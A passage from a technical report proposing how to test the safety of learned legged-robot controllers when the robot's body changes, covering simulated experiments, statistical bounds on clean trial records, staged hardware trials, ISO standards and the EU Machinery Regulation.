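The largest violation should grow with the time T a controller needs to identify the new body and the rate λ at which the body's errors grow if uncorrected. For a falling robot, the theory predicts that a deviation grows to roughly e^(λT) times its starting size, so the logarithm of the peak should rise linearly with λT until the robot hits the ground. Experimenters can set T directly by giving a policy the true body parameters 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 seconds after the change, and vary λ by mounting a load higher or lower. If the peak barely changes between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, the prediction is wrong, and the policy's ordinary feedback must be protecting the robot without knowledge of its body. LocoFormer's recovery from a locked knee makes such protection a real possibility.

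A change that happens while the robot stands still should take longer to identify than the same change during varied motion. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) trained policies to move in ways that reveal the body's properties. The robots learned to stand and make small and medium movements, and the motors' maximum torque and speed were the hardest properties to identify. A loss of maximum torque should therefore go undetected at rest, as long as the motors can still hold the robot up. Added mass, by contrast, makes the legs sag even at rest. The prediction is wrong if a policy identifies lost torque as quickly when standing as when walking.

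Extra delay between command and motor should most harm the policies that adapt fastest. The theory above gives this result for conventional adaptive controllers but, according to *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, not for the L1 design. A learned policy could resemble either, so experimenters could train versions with histories of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 second and test each with 0, 20, 40 and 60 milliseconds of added delay. Because a short history also gives noisier estimates, they would need to compare how much each version worsens as the delay grows. The prediction fails if the 0.1-second version worsens no more than the others.

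A safety filter that still uses the old body's model should fail most often when the change reduces control authority. In the earlier braking example, the robot hit the obstacle because its brakes had only half the strength its controller assumed. If the brakes are stronger than the filter assumes, the robot only brakes earlier than necessary. A faulty speed sensor could make this prediction wrong. If the sensor reads 30% low on a cart that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 4 m/s², the filter allows 0.06 metres for a stop that needs 0.125, about the same proportional shortfall as when braking strength is halved.

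Rare bursts of violations should appear only in long runs. Thirty minutes of simulated walking can be done as one run or as 90 runs of 20 seconds. If violations occur by chance at a constant rate, the two setups should produce about the same number. If slow drift causes them, they should appear mainly late in the long run, especially when it alternates long periods of standing with sharp movements. A recurrent policy can drift more than one whose memory covers a fixed number of steps. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) gives a reason for concern, although it studies general sequence networks, not robots. A recurrent network can run for any length of time, but its architecture alone does not make behaviour learned on short sequences carry over to long ones.

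### The changes of body

Each change comes in several sizes, from mild to severe. Li and colleagues trained their quadruped with masses of up to 7 kilograms, so the 2.5 and 5 kilogram masses are within their training range and the 10 kilogram mass is outside it. The longest delay is close to the one that caused problems for the F-15's neural network.

| Change | Sizes | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
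| Mass | 2.5, 5 or 10 kg on the trunk | Change the inertia to match |
| Joint range | One leg's joints limited to 50%, 30% or 10% of their range | Include the current angles in the new range |
| Motor strength | Maximum torque in one leg cut by 20%, 50% or 80% | Record both commanded and applied torque |
| Delay | 10, 20 or 60 ms added to every command | Use physics steps much shorter than the delay |
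| Reversed axis | One knee | Test the motor alone, then motor and angle sensor together |
| Link length | One lower leg 5%, 15% or 30% longer | Make the change while that foot is in the air |
| Sensor scale | One knee's angle and speed readings multiplied by 0.95, 0.8 or 0.5 | Score the run with the true values |

The precautions prevent violations caused by the simulation itself. If a lower leg suddenly grows while its foot is on the ground, the foot ends up inside the floor and the simulator pushes it out with an enormous force. The two kinds of reversed axis cause different failures. If only the motor is reversed, the PD controller drives the joint away from its target. If the angle sensor is reversed too, the PD controller remains stable, but the policy moves the leg in the wrong direction.

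*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) already suggested testing faults like these, using a walker with an occasionally unresponsive leg motor and a humanoid with a shifting load. The larger gap is in the timing of the change.

### Timing

The best template for this part comes from work on robot arms. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) ran each simulated task three times: without a change, with the change in place when the affected instruction began, and with the change arriving while the arm was moving. All three runs shared the same actions until that instruction began. Comparing the first two runs shows how much the changed world hurts performance, and comparing the last two shows the added effect of the change arriving mid-motion.

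Across ten policies, a change in the robot's observations, such as sensor noise, reduced task success by 5.4 percentage points less when it arrived in mid-motion. Timing had no detectable effect for physical changes. However, the only changes to the robot itself were a push on the arm and a block slipping from the gripper, neither of which alters the body for long, and the score measured task success rather than constraint violations. The results therefore leave open whether a lasting change of body causes worse violations when it arrives mid-run.

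For the walking robot, the change would either be present from the first step, with the robot at rest, or arrive during quiet standing, steady walking or varied walking. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026) gives a method for producing the varied walking, which is to replace the usual commands with ones sampled from the whole permitted range, including small ones. The quiet standing must last longer than the policy's memory. A rule fixed beforehand, such as the third landing of the front right foot after ten seconds, should determine when a change during walking occurs, so that nobody can pick a convenient moment.

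Most runs should continue for 30 seconds after the change, since Liu and colleagues reported recoveries lasting up to 7–8 seconds. A smaller number should last 30 minutes to reveal any bursts.

### The controllers to compare

Six of the seven conditions use the same frozen walking policy. They differ only in the body description given to the policy and the safety filter applied after it. Li and colleagues also kept the policy's weights fixed while changing the source of its body description, but for their simulations they report only average reward and how long each run lasted.

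| Arm | Body description given to the policy | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Old body | None |
| Online identification | Estimate from recent motion | None |
| Oracle policy | True body, from the moment of the change | None |
| Fixed robust controller | None | None |
| Filter with true model | Estimate from recent motion | Uses the true body |
| Filter with old model | Estimate from recent motion | Uses the old body |
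| Filter with a set of bodies | Estimate from recent motion | Requires safety for every body in the set |

The fixed robust controller is a separate policy without memory, trained on the same range of bodies for the same number of steps. An implicit policy such as LocoFormer can serve as a second version of the online-identification arm.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Oracle on the new body and on the old one | Harm that remains even when the policy knows its body |
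| Online identification and oracle | Harm from having to identify the body |
| Online identification and no adaptation | Benefit of updating the description |
| Online identification and fixed robust controller | Whether adapting is safer than one cautious style of movement |
| Filter with true model and no filter | The most this filter could add |
| Filters with true and old models | Harm from an outdated model |
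| Filters with true model and set of bodies | Price of allowing for uncertainty |

The oracle is a useful reference but not the safest possible controller, because its training rewarded walking and penalised violations without forbidding them. On the cart, the exact safe set is a better reference.

All three filters need the same fallback for moments when no command is acceptable, or the comparison will partly measure differences between fallbacks. The experiment should also record how often each filter uses it. It should use two versions of the set of bodies, one that contains the new body and one that narrowly excludes it, because the guarantee applies only when the set contains the new body.

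### Measures for the first second

Each constraint needs its own score. It helps to scale h so that 1 is a full margin and 0 is the limit. For a joint speed limit of 15 radians per second, for example, h = 1 − |speed|/15. If the body changes at time t₀ and the run ends at t₁, the main measures are:

- time to first violation: the earliest t ≥ t₀ with h < 0, minus t₀
- peak excess: the largest value of −h between t₀ and t₁, or zero if h never falls below zero
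- total time in violation: the combined length of all periods with h < 0
- estimation error: φ̂ − φ for each property, divided by the size of the change

The test should record whether the estimation error is positive or negative, since overestimating motor strength is usually more dangerous than underestimating it. Identification time can be the moment after which the error's magnitude stays below 10% for at least 0.2 seconds.

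Experimenters should also report violation rates separately for the adaptation window and the period after it. A ten-second window for every arm would cover the recoveries described above, and the first second of that window should have its own reported rate. Experimenters should fix these boundaries before the first run.

The following numbers are invented to show why this matters. Both policies have a joint speed limit of 15 radians per second, and each run lasts 30 seconds after the change of body.

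| Invented result | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Time in violation, whole run | 1% | 1% |
| Time in violation, first second | 30% | 1% |
| Time in violation, seconds 1 to 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Time in violation, seconds 10 to 30 | 0% | 1% |
| Median time to first violation | 0.2 s | 9 s |
| Peak excess | 60%, or 24 rad/s | 3%, or 15.5 rad/s |

Policies A and B score the same when averaged over the run. With a lower leg 0.2 metres long, policy A swings the foot at 4.8 metres per second relative to the thigh in the first second. Policy B never exceeds 3.1 metres per second but breaks the limit throughout the run. Policy A therefore has after-window survival from the end of the first second, while policy B has no form of survival. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests simulated robots whose mass, inertia, damping and friction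 are hidden from them, and it reports safety as the frequency of violations per time step, which alone could not distinguish A from B.

Falls can distort the totals in the opposite direction. If a robot falls after half a second and the run ends, it has had little time to break other limits, so it may seem gentler on its motors than a robot that stays up. The balance constraint should therefore count as broken from the fall to the planned end of the run, and violation rates for the other constraints should be given per second of walking. A graph of the share of runs still free of violations at each moment handles early endings better than an average time to first violation, because runs without a violation have no such time to include in the average.

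A policy can also lower its violation rate by disengaging from the task under unfamiliar conditions, as *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, warns. The test should therefore report each arm's rate of safe success, meaning the share of runs that reach the goal without a violation, alongside its violation rates.

To capture peaks, the log needs a value at every physics step, because a foot can strike the ground and rebound within a few milliseconds, between two decisions of a policy that acts every 20 milliseconds. Keeping the raw signals also lets experimenters recalculate the results with other limits. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) shows why a single count of collisions is not enough. Its benchmark flags an episode as a collision when something disturbs the hazard. The robot had touched the hazard in 82% of flagged episodes without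 the safety filter but only 48% with it, so the filter had removed a larger share of the contacts than of the light disturbances.

### Paired seeds and a common starting state

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers in a simulation. If every arm uses the same seed, each meets the same ground, commands, sensor noise and pushes, and the experiment can compare them run by run. Suppose results vary with standard deviation σ, and the results of two arms with the same seed have a correlation ρ. The variance of their difference is

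2σ²(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.8, the variance of the difference between paired runs is 0.4σ², compared with 2σ² for unrelated runs, so pairing achieves the same precision with a fifth of the runs. The program should generate all noise and pushes in advance. Otherwise, if one arm of the experiment drew an extra random number, it would receive different noise from the other arm from then on.

Runs with the same seed can still be in different states when the body changes at t₀, because different controllers walk differently. One version of the experiment should use the same controller in every run until t₀, fill each policy's memory with the recorded history, and then hand over control. This isolates the response to the change. But it also leaves out an important benefit of a cautious filter, which might have slowed the robot before anything went wrong, so a second version should let each tested controller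 run the robot from the beginning.

The experiment also needs a null change, in which the software performs every step of a change but leaves the values as they were. A difference between experimental arms means little unless it is larger than the differences a null change produces. In Pakdamansavoji's null test, 283 of 293 runs reproduced the original exactly, and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction. Restoring a saved state had moved things by up to a centimetre in that simulator, so each run instead replayed its actions from the start.

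### Unfamiliar bodies and misleading comparisons

Neither the policy nor its estimator must be trained on the test bodies. Some test bodies should fall within the range of the training bodies, some should fall outside it, and some should combine changes that appeared only separately in training, such as a heavy load and a weak motor. The test should report results for each group separately, because success within the training range is weak evidence of success outside it.

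*Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026), a preprint, describes errors that make policies seem to transfer between robots better than they do. It proposes eight checks and applies them to eleven claims from one research programme. Several of the checks apply directly to a safety test.

Running more seeds on the same body does not increase the number of bodies tested. In one of the preprint's cases, an analysis treated 126 rows of data as independent, although they came from 42 pairs of robots with three seeds each. Averaging each pair's results across seeds first increased the width of the confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.58. In the proposed experiment, even a thousand runs on ten bodies would provide little evidence about an eleventh body.

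The test should also compare the adaptive policy with the strongest simple baselines. The preprint found that a detailed comparison of robot bodies predicted transfer no better than a single label for whether the robot was an arm. A similar control here would always give the policy the average body from training instead of the online estimate. If the policy performs as well with the average, it is not benefiting from identification. Another baseline would stop walking and crouch at the first large tracking error. It would score poorly on safe success, but if the adaptive policy breaks more limits than this baseline, continuing to walk is hard to justify.

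Two measures can be correlated simply because both are calculated from the same quantity. In one example from the preprint, a correlation of magnitude 0.83 was exactly what two unrelated success rates would have produced, because one of the rates appeared in both measures. Experimenters could easily make the same mistake when testing whether slow identification causes large violations, if they counted the body as identified once the violations stopped. Identification time would then depend on the violations by definition, so it has to be determined from the estimate alone.

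An implicit policy has no explicit estimate of the body's properties, so researchers would have to train a second network, called a probe, to read them from the policy's memory. A probe that is too simple can miss this information. In another of the preprint's cases, a simple linear probe identified which of three bodies a network was controlling with 40% accuracy, close to chance, while a nonlinear probe reached 98%. The probe's training and test data should also come from different runs, and researchers should try the same probe on the raw sensor history to check whether the policy's memory adds anything.

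The cases come from a single programme, mostly in simulation and mostly with policies that imitate demonstrations, and the preprint does not claim to measure how common these errors are elsewhere. One of its central comparisons reports correlations of 0.283 and 0.579 and a gap of 0.383, but the two correlations differ by 0.296. The checks are still useful even if some of the reported numbers need correction, because they rest on ordinary statistical reasoning. Passing them would rule out particular mistakes but would not prove that the result is right.

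### Searching for the worst change

Random testing can miss a dangerous combination. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, pushed a simulated four-legged robot with forces of up to 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard tests with random pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials. A second neural network, trained to choose the pushes, made the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who had five minutes each, only three made the robot fall.

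The researchers then attacked a stronger policy that had competed in a US government robotics challenge, using misleading commands, errors in the robot's sense of its own tilt, and pushes on the feet. They limited each kind of disturbance. Within those limits, no single kind made the robot fall, but every combination of two did. A search over changes of body should likewise vary the type, size and timing of the change together with the walking commands.

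The goal of the search matters as much as its range. When Shi and colleagues trained the attacking network simply to lower the walking policy's reward, it made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall. *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (2022) evolves the lengths and thicknesses of a robot's parts to minimise its total reward, with the body constant throughout each run. That can find bodies on which a policy walks poorly, but a safety test should search for the lowest h. In outline, the search would

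minimise, over the change, its timing and the commands, the lowest h of the adaptive policy,

while requiring that the oracle policy keeps h ≥ 0 in the same situation. Without that requirement, the search would mostly return bodies too damaged for any policy. With it, each result is a failure that knowledge of the body could have prevented.

Each constraint is worth searching separately, because Shi and colleagues found different weaknesses when they changed the goal of the search. One attack made a knee motor exceed its torque limit when a single foot touched down. A search for falls might have missed this failure.

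The search can also find the smallest change that breaks a limit. In tests on flat ground, the stronger policy withstood tilt errors of up to 2 degrees but not 3, both in simulation and on the real robot. A similar figure for lost motor strength or added delay would be more useful to an operator than a list of extreme failures. Estimating how often such a change occurs would still require a representative sample of bodies. If developers retrain the policy on the failures, they need a new search, because the old attacks no longer target its weakest points. Shi and colleagues retrained a policy against pushes from one side, and a new attacker then made it fall mainly by pushing from the other side.

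### What existing simulators can supply

The physics simulator MuJoCo can already run most of the experiment. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation, a program can safely change masses, inertias, link positions and most motor gains during a run if it then calls a function to update the values that depend on them. Identical complete states also produce identical results, which suits paired runs. MuJoCo added adjustable motor and sensor delays in February 2026, along with a system-identification toolbox.

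Changing the size of a collision shape during a run is unsafe in MuJoCo, so lengthening the lower leg requires moving the foot as a separate part. MuJoCo also resets the simulation automatically when a value becomes invalid or too large. The reset could hide a violent movement by returning the robot to its standing start pose, so the test program must detect each reset and count it as a failure.

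Isaac Lab, which Li and colleagues used for training, can simulate many robots in parallel and vary their physical properties. But *Isaac Lab* (2025) says that programs can change the scale of a robot's shapes only before the simulation starts. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* says that changing parameters during a run can alter the order of calculations and make otherwise identical runs diverge. Isaac Lab's *Known Issues* warns that the same actions from the same state can give different results in two parallel copies, and that contact readings can be out of date just after a reset. Isaac Lab is therefore better suited to training the policies and to the broad search than to exact pairing. Another simulator, Newton, offers command delays for individual joints and several models of motor limits.

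Existing benchmarks cover other parts of the design. *safe-control-gym* (2021) provides known equations, explicit constraints and repeatable disturbances for a pole on a cart and for simple drones, so it could replace or supplement the braking cart. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) combines changed physical parameters with delays, noise and stuck sensors, and found that even the mildest combination sharply reduced performance. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) can disturb a robot's observations, actions and dynamics, and can let an attacker choose the disturbance.

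The main missing piece is a standard way to schedule a lasting change of body during a run. For example, *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots, can vary mass, centre of mass, friction and motor gains when a run resets, but during a run it schedules only pushes and other forces. A short program could add the scheduled changes of mass and motor strength in MuJoCo. The filter that checks a whole set of possible four-legged bodies would take much more work, because it has to predict contacts for every body in the set within the 20 milliseconds between commands.

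## From hardware trials to a claim that a robot is safe

A simulator relies on a model of the robot's motors, contacts and delays, and these properties become uncertain when the body changes. In the earlier braking example, the robot hit an obstacle because its controller assumed brakes twice as strong as the real ones. A simulator with the same error would show the robot stopping in time, no matter how many times it was run.

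Contact forces depend on values that engineers may never have measured on the new body. When a hand of effective mass m moves at speed v into a surface of stiffness k, the peak force is roughly v√(km). A 2-kilogram hand moving at 0.5 metres per second produces 71 newtons if k is 10,000 newtons per metre and 141 newtons if k is 40,000. Simulators often soften contacts to keep the calculation stable, so they can underestimate the peak.

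Kim and colleagues' review of safe manipulation warns that a policy can still succeed at its task on hardware while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds. For example, it may place objects accurately but exceed a force limit or trigger an intervention too late. Simulation is still useful for finding failures and choosing which trials to run on a real robot.

### Hardware trials in stages

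The five stages below are a proposed way to bring a legged robot up to full speed. An arm bolted to a bench could follow them without the gantry, an overhead frame with a rope that catches a legged robot if it falls.

| Stage | Set-up | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Single joints | Robot hangs clear of the floor, with torque capped | Every joint turns the right way, and its measured delay and torque match the model |
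| Unchanged body | Slack gantry rope, low speed | The stop circuit works in every posture the robot uses |
| New body from the start | Dummy load or joint stop fitted before the run | Force, speed and balance stay within limits |
| Change during a run | Load added or joint restricted while the robot moves | The same limits hold from the moment of the change |
| Full speed and torque | Fenced area, with the rope only to catch falls | Enough clean runs to support the intended claim |

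Experimenters should set the limits before each stage and repeat the single-joint tests after replacing a motor or changing the control interface. They also need to check the safeguards, because each safeguard can change the body or hide a violation.

A gantry rope can make balancing easier, even if it doesn't pull the robot sideways. In the earlier pendulum example, the robot had 0.28 seconds before its fall became unavoidable. If a taut rope carries a fifth of the robot's weight, the lean grows more slowly and the motors can hold a lean of 10 degrees instead of 8, so the robot has 0.36 seconds. A force sensor in the rope would show when the rope was helping, and a fall that the rope catches should count as a fall.

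Capping the torque has the opposite effect on balance. With half the torque, the same robot can hold a lean of only 4 degrees, and its time falls to 0.14 seconds. The cap can therefore cause falls that full torque would have prevented. It also hides overloads unless the log includes the torque the policy commanded.

Low speed reduces the damage from a collision, but it can also hide instability. The MIT rule described earlier was stable at a small command but unstable when the command was doubled. Slow movement also gives the policy less information about its body, so a run without problems at half speed is weak evidence that the robot is safe at full speed.

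A dummy load needs the right shape and position as well as the right mass. Five kilograms mounted 5 centimetres from the trunk's centre add about 0.01 kg·m² to the trunk's moment of inertia, not counting the load's moment of inertia about its own centre. Mounted 30 centimetres away, they add 0.45 kg·m². A rigid steel plate also cannot reproduce the movement of a sloshing liquid or a swinging bag.

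Independent sensors are necessary because the robot's own sensors may have changed. Cameras around the room can track the robot's motion without touching it, but a force sensor on the wrist adds weight. A 0.3-kilogram sensor mounted 0.8 metres from the shoulder adds 2.4 newton-metres to the torque needed to hold the arm out. Fitting a dummy of the same weight in the comparison runs keeps the added load equal.

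A slow sensor can miss the peak force of an impact. If an impact lasts 2 milliseconds and peaks at 200 newtons, a sensor that averages over 10 milliseconds reads only about 25 newtons. A scoring rule can also miss short impacts. Kim and colleagues describe a test that fails a robot only after the force exceeds 30 newtons for three consecutive steps. At 50 steps a second, a 20-millisecond impact of any strength would not count as a failure.

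The stop circuit should respond to these independent sensors and cut or limit the power without going through the policy. A robot that needs power to stand will fall when stopped, so the rope has to catch it or a separate controller has to lower it. Stopping a run also prevents experimenters from seeing what the policy would have done next.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose n independent runs contain no violation. If the true violation rate were p, a record that clean would have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

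(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a robot completes n independent runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. Three hundred clean runs therefore support a claim that the rate is below 1%. If one run contains a violation, the same claim needs about 473 runs.

At 30 seconds each, 300 runs take 2.5 hours of motion. Supporting a claim of "below 0.01%" takes 30,000 runs, or 250 hours. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often bodies change in service. If the body of each robot in a fleet of 1,000 changes once a day, a 1% rate means about ten violations a day.

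Small trials leave much more doubt. Li and colleagues' quadruped succeeded in eight of ten attempts with restricted joints, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 97% for its success rate. The policy could therefore fail more often than it succeeds.

Experimenters need to decide in advance how to count runs that are stopped early. Suppose the stop circuit ends 12 of 300 runs and the other 288 have no violations. Leaving out the 12 gives an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate. Counting them as violations raises the bound to about 6%. The second figure is safer to report, unless an independent record shows that a stop had nothing to do with the robot's behaviour.

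Changing the policy after a violation restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs. If a developer tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

### Sampling bodies as well as runs

The 3/n rule assumes independent runs, but runs on one robot share its wiring, calibration and gearbox wear. In the extreme case, a robot either breaks the constraint on every run or never does. Three hundred clean runs on one robot then count as a single observation, and up to 95% of other robots could still be unsafe. Testing ten randomly chosen robots and finding no violations lowers that bound to 26%. Eschmann and colleagues' tests on ten real quadcopters were unusually broad for this field, but even a perfect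 record on all ten would leave the bound at 26%.

Most cases lie between that extreme and full independence. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same robot. If each robot makes m runs, a common approximation treats n runs as equivalent to

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table uses an assumed ρ of 0.2 and 300 clean runs in total.

| Robots | Runs on each | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate upper bound |
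|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 7% |
| 60 | 5 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |

Testing more robots therefore strengthens the claim far more than running more trials on the same robot. Experimenters cannot estimate ρ from a record with no violations, so they have to assume a value or estimate it from a continuous measure such as peak force.

Before sampling bodies, experimenters have to specify which ones the claim covers, including the range of loads, wear, production batches and repairs. They can then draw robots at random from that population instead of using the newest machine in the laboratory. One robot can stand in for several bodies if experimenters change its loads, lower legs or joint stops, but these versions share the same motors and wiring, so they are not fully independent.

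Each type of change also needs enough runs of its own. If 300 clean runs are split equally among six types, each type has 50 runs and an upper bound of about 6% on its failure rate. A single rate for all 300 runs could hide that a policy handles added loads well but locked joints badly.

### What to repeat after a change

A safety case is a structured argument that connects a claim of safety to its evidence and assumptions. Kim and colleagues recommend that it describe the robot, gripper, sensors, form of commands, workspace, distance from people, contact limits, and procedures for intervention and recovery. Anyone who changes one of these can then see which parts of the argument depend on it.

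Their review separates knowledge that may transfer between robots, such as the rule "avoid people", from claims tied to one body. Spatial limits need new checks against the target robot's geometry, calibration, payload and tool. Limits on contact depend even more closely on the gripper and motors. The review calls for explicit boundaries on what to retest after a change but leaves the details to future work. The table suggests where those boundaries could lie.

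| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Reach, clearance, stopping distance, contact force, balance, and the filter's model | Rules about which objects and people to avoid |
| Sensors | Calibration, delay, clearance and alarm thresholds | Tests of brakes and mechanical strength |
| Action interface | Direction, units, speed and timing of every command, and the filter's handling of them | Object recognition and mechanical tests |
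| Policy model | Behaviour, violation rates and the triggers for alarms or human help | Tests of the brakes and of a separate safety filter |

The last row includes updates that seem minor. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model or compressing it into a smaller one can change its actions and confidence scores. A failure detector set up for the old model may then warn too late.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety enforcement should be kept outside the foundation model, where engineers can verify and update it separately and the model cannot bypass it. This separation saves work when only the foundation model changes, but much less when a new body makes the safety filter's own model of the robot wrong.

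A policy that identifies its body while moving makes the safety case harder, because its behaviour can change without a software update. The safety case could state the range of estimated masses, delays and motor strengths that the tests covered. If an estimate left that range, the robot would stop or switch to a fallback until someone had assessed the new condition. This would work only if the estimates were accurate enough to reveal the change in time.

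### The ISO standards

The current edition of ISO 10218-1, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots, treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). A robot that meets the standard therefore still needs a safety assessment together with its gripper, task and surroundings, which ISO 10218-2 covers. ISO 10218-1 does not apply to robots made before its publication in February 2025 or to settings open to the public. Its published scope sets no rule for a replaced controller or a changed body, so any such rule would be in the detailed clauses.

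BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that no existing ISO standard covers industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Under ISO's definition, these robots could also become unstable without power. A separate project, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap in the standards.

ISO 25785-1 was still a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had started consultation on a committee draft. The text can still change and does not yet impose requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, work on a European version began in January 2026. The ISO draft's scope covers workplaces closed to the public, excludes homes, and does not mention online identification. A later Part 2 will deal with integrating the robots into applications.

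### Substantial modification under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, sets explicit rules for changing a machine that is already on the market or in use. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires more protection. The added protection must be either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

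A substantial modification can be physical or digital, so both a longer arm and a new policy can qualify. Suppose a company installs a foundation model that the arm's manufacturer did not plan for. The modification is substantial if the new movements require a sensor that detects people and stops the arm, and connecting that sensor means altering the safety controller. If the existing fence already provides enough protection, the modification is not substantial, even though the arm moves differently.

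Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must assess the machine again and declare that it complies. People who modify their own machine for private use are exempt. Importers and distributors face a lower threshold and take on these duties if their modification might affect compliance.

In the adopted text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, limit how much work the modifier must repeat. If a change affects only some machines in an assembly, nobody has to repeat tests on the others. Repairs that leave compliance intact are not substantial modifications. Manufacturers should also cover the software updates they foresee in their original risk assessment.

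A knee that jams mid-stride does not fit this definition well, because nobody has modified the robot. Other requirements apply instead. Faults in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and manufacturers must take all necessary steps to prevent moving parts from jamming accidentally. An emergency stop must work quickly without creating additional risks, which for a walking robot would include falling on someone.

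Some trials may fall outside the Regulation, because it exempts machines specially designed and built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. A commercial robot bought by a laboratory does not clearly qualify for this exemption.

### Does the law cover a controller that identifies its body?

The Regulation has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy, though it does not mention online identification. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

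The Regulation also prohibits uncontrolled parameter changes that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine makes to its own settings while learning. An adaptive controller changes its parameters by design. Limiting the estimates by projection could help a manufacturer show that these changes are controlled, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the robot is safe with every permitted estimate, including wrong ones.

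If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an organisation officially authorised to assess products. A policy that only chooses where to place a box may not need this stricter assessment. A learned estimator that gives a safety filter the robot's mass is more likely to count as part of a safety function, and so is a policy that keeps a heavy robot from falling onto people.

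The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer could argue that a policy with frozen weights does not evolve. But a regulator could reasonably classify it as partially self-evolving, because its memory can still make it adaptive. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the European Commission's guidance on the Regulation is still in draft and may change.

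In July 2026 the European Union moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery from the general AI Act into this Regulation. The Commission must set them out in further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028, and they must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission could use the new requirements to settle whether a policy that adapts through memory counts as self-evolving.
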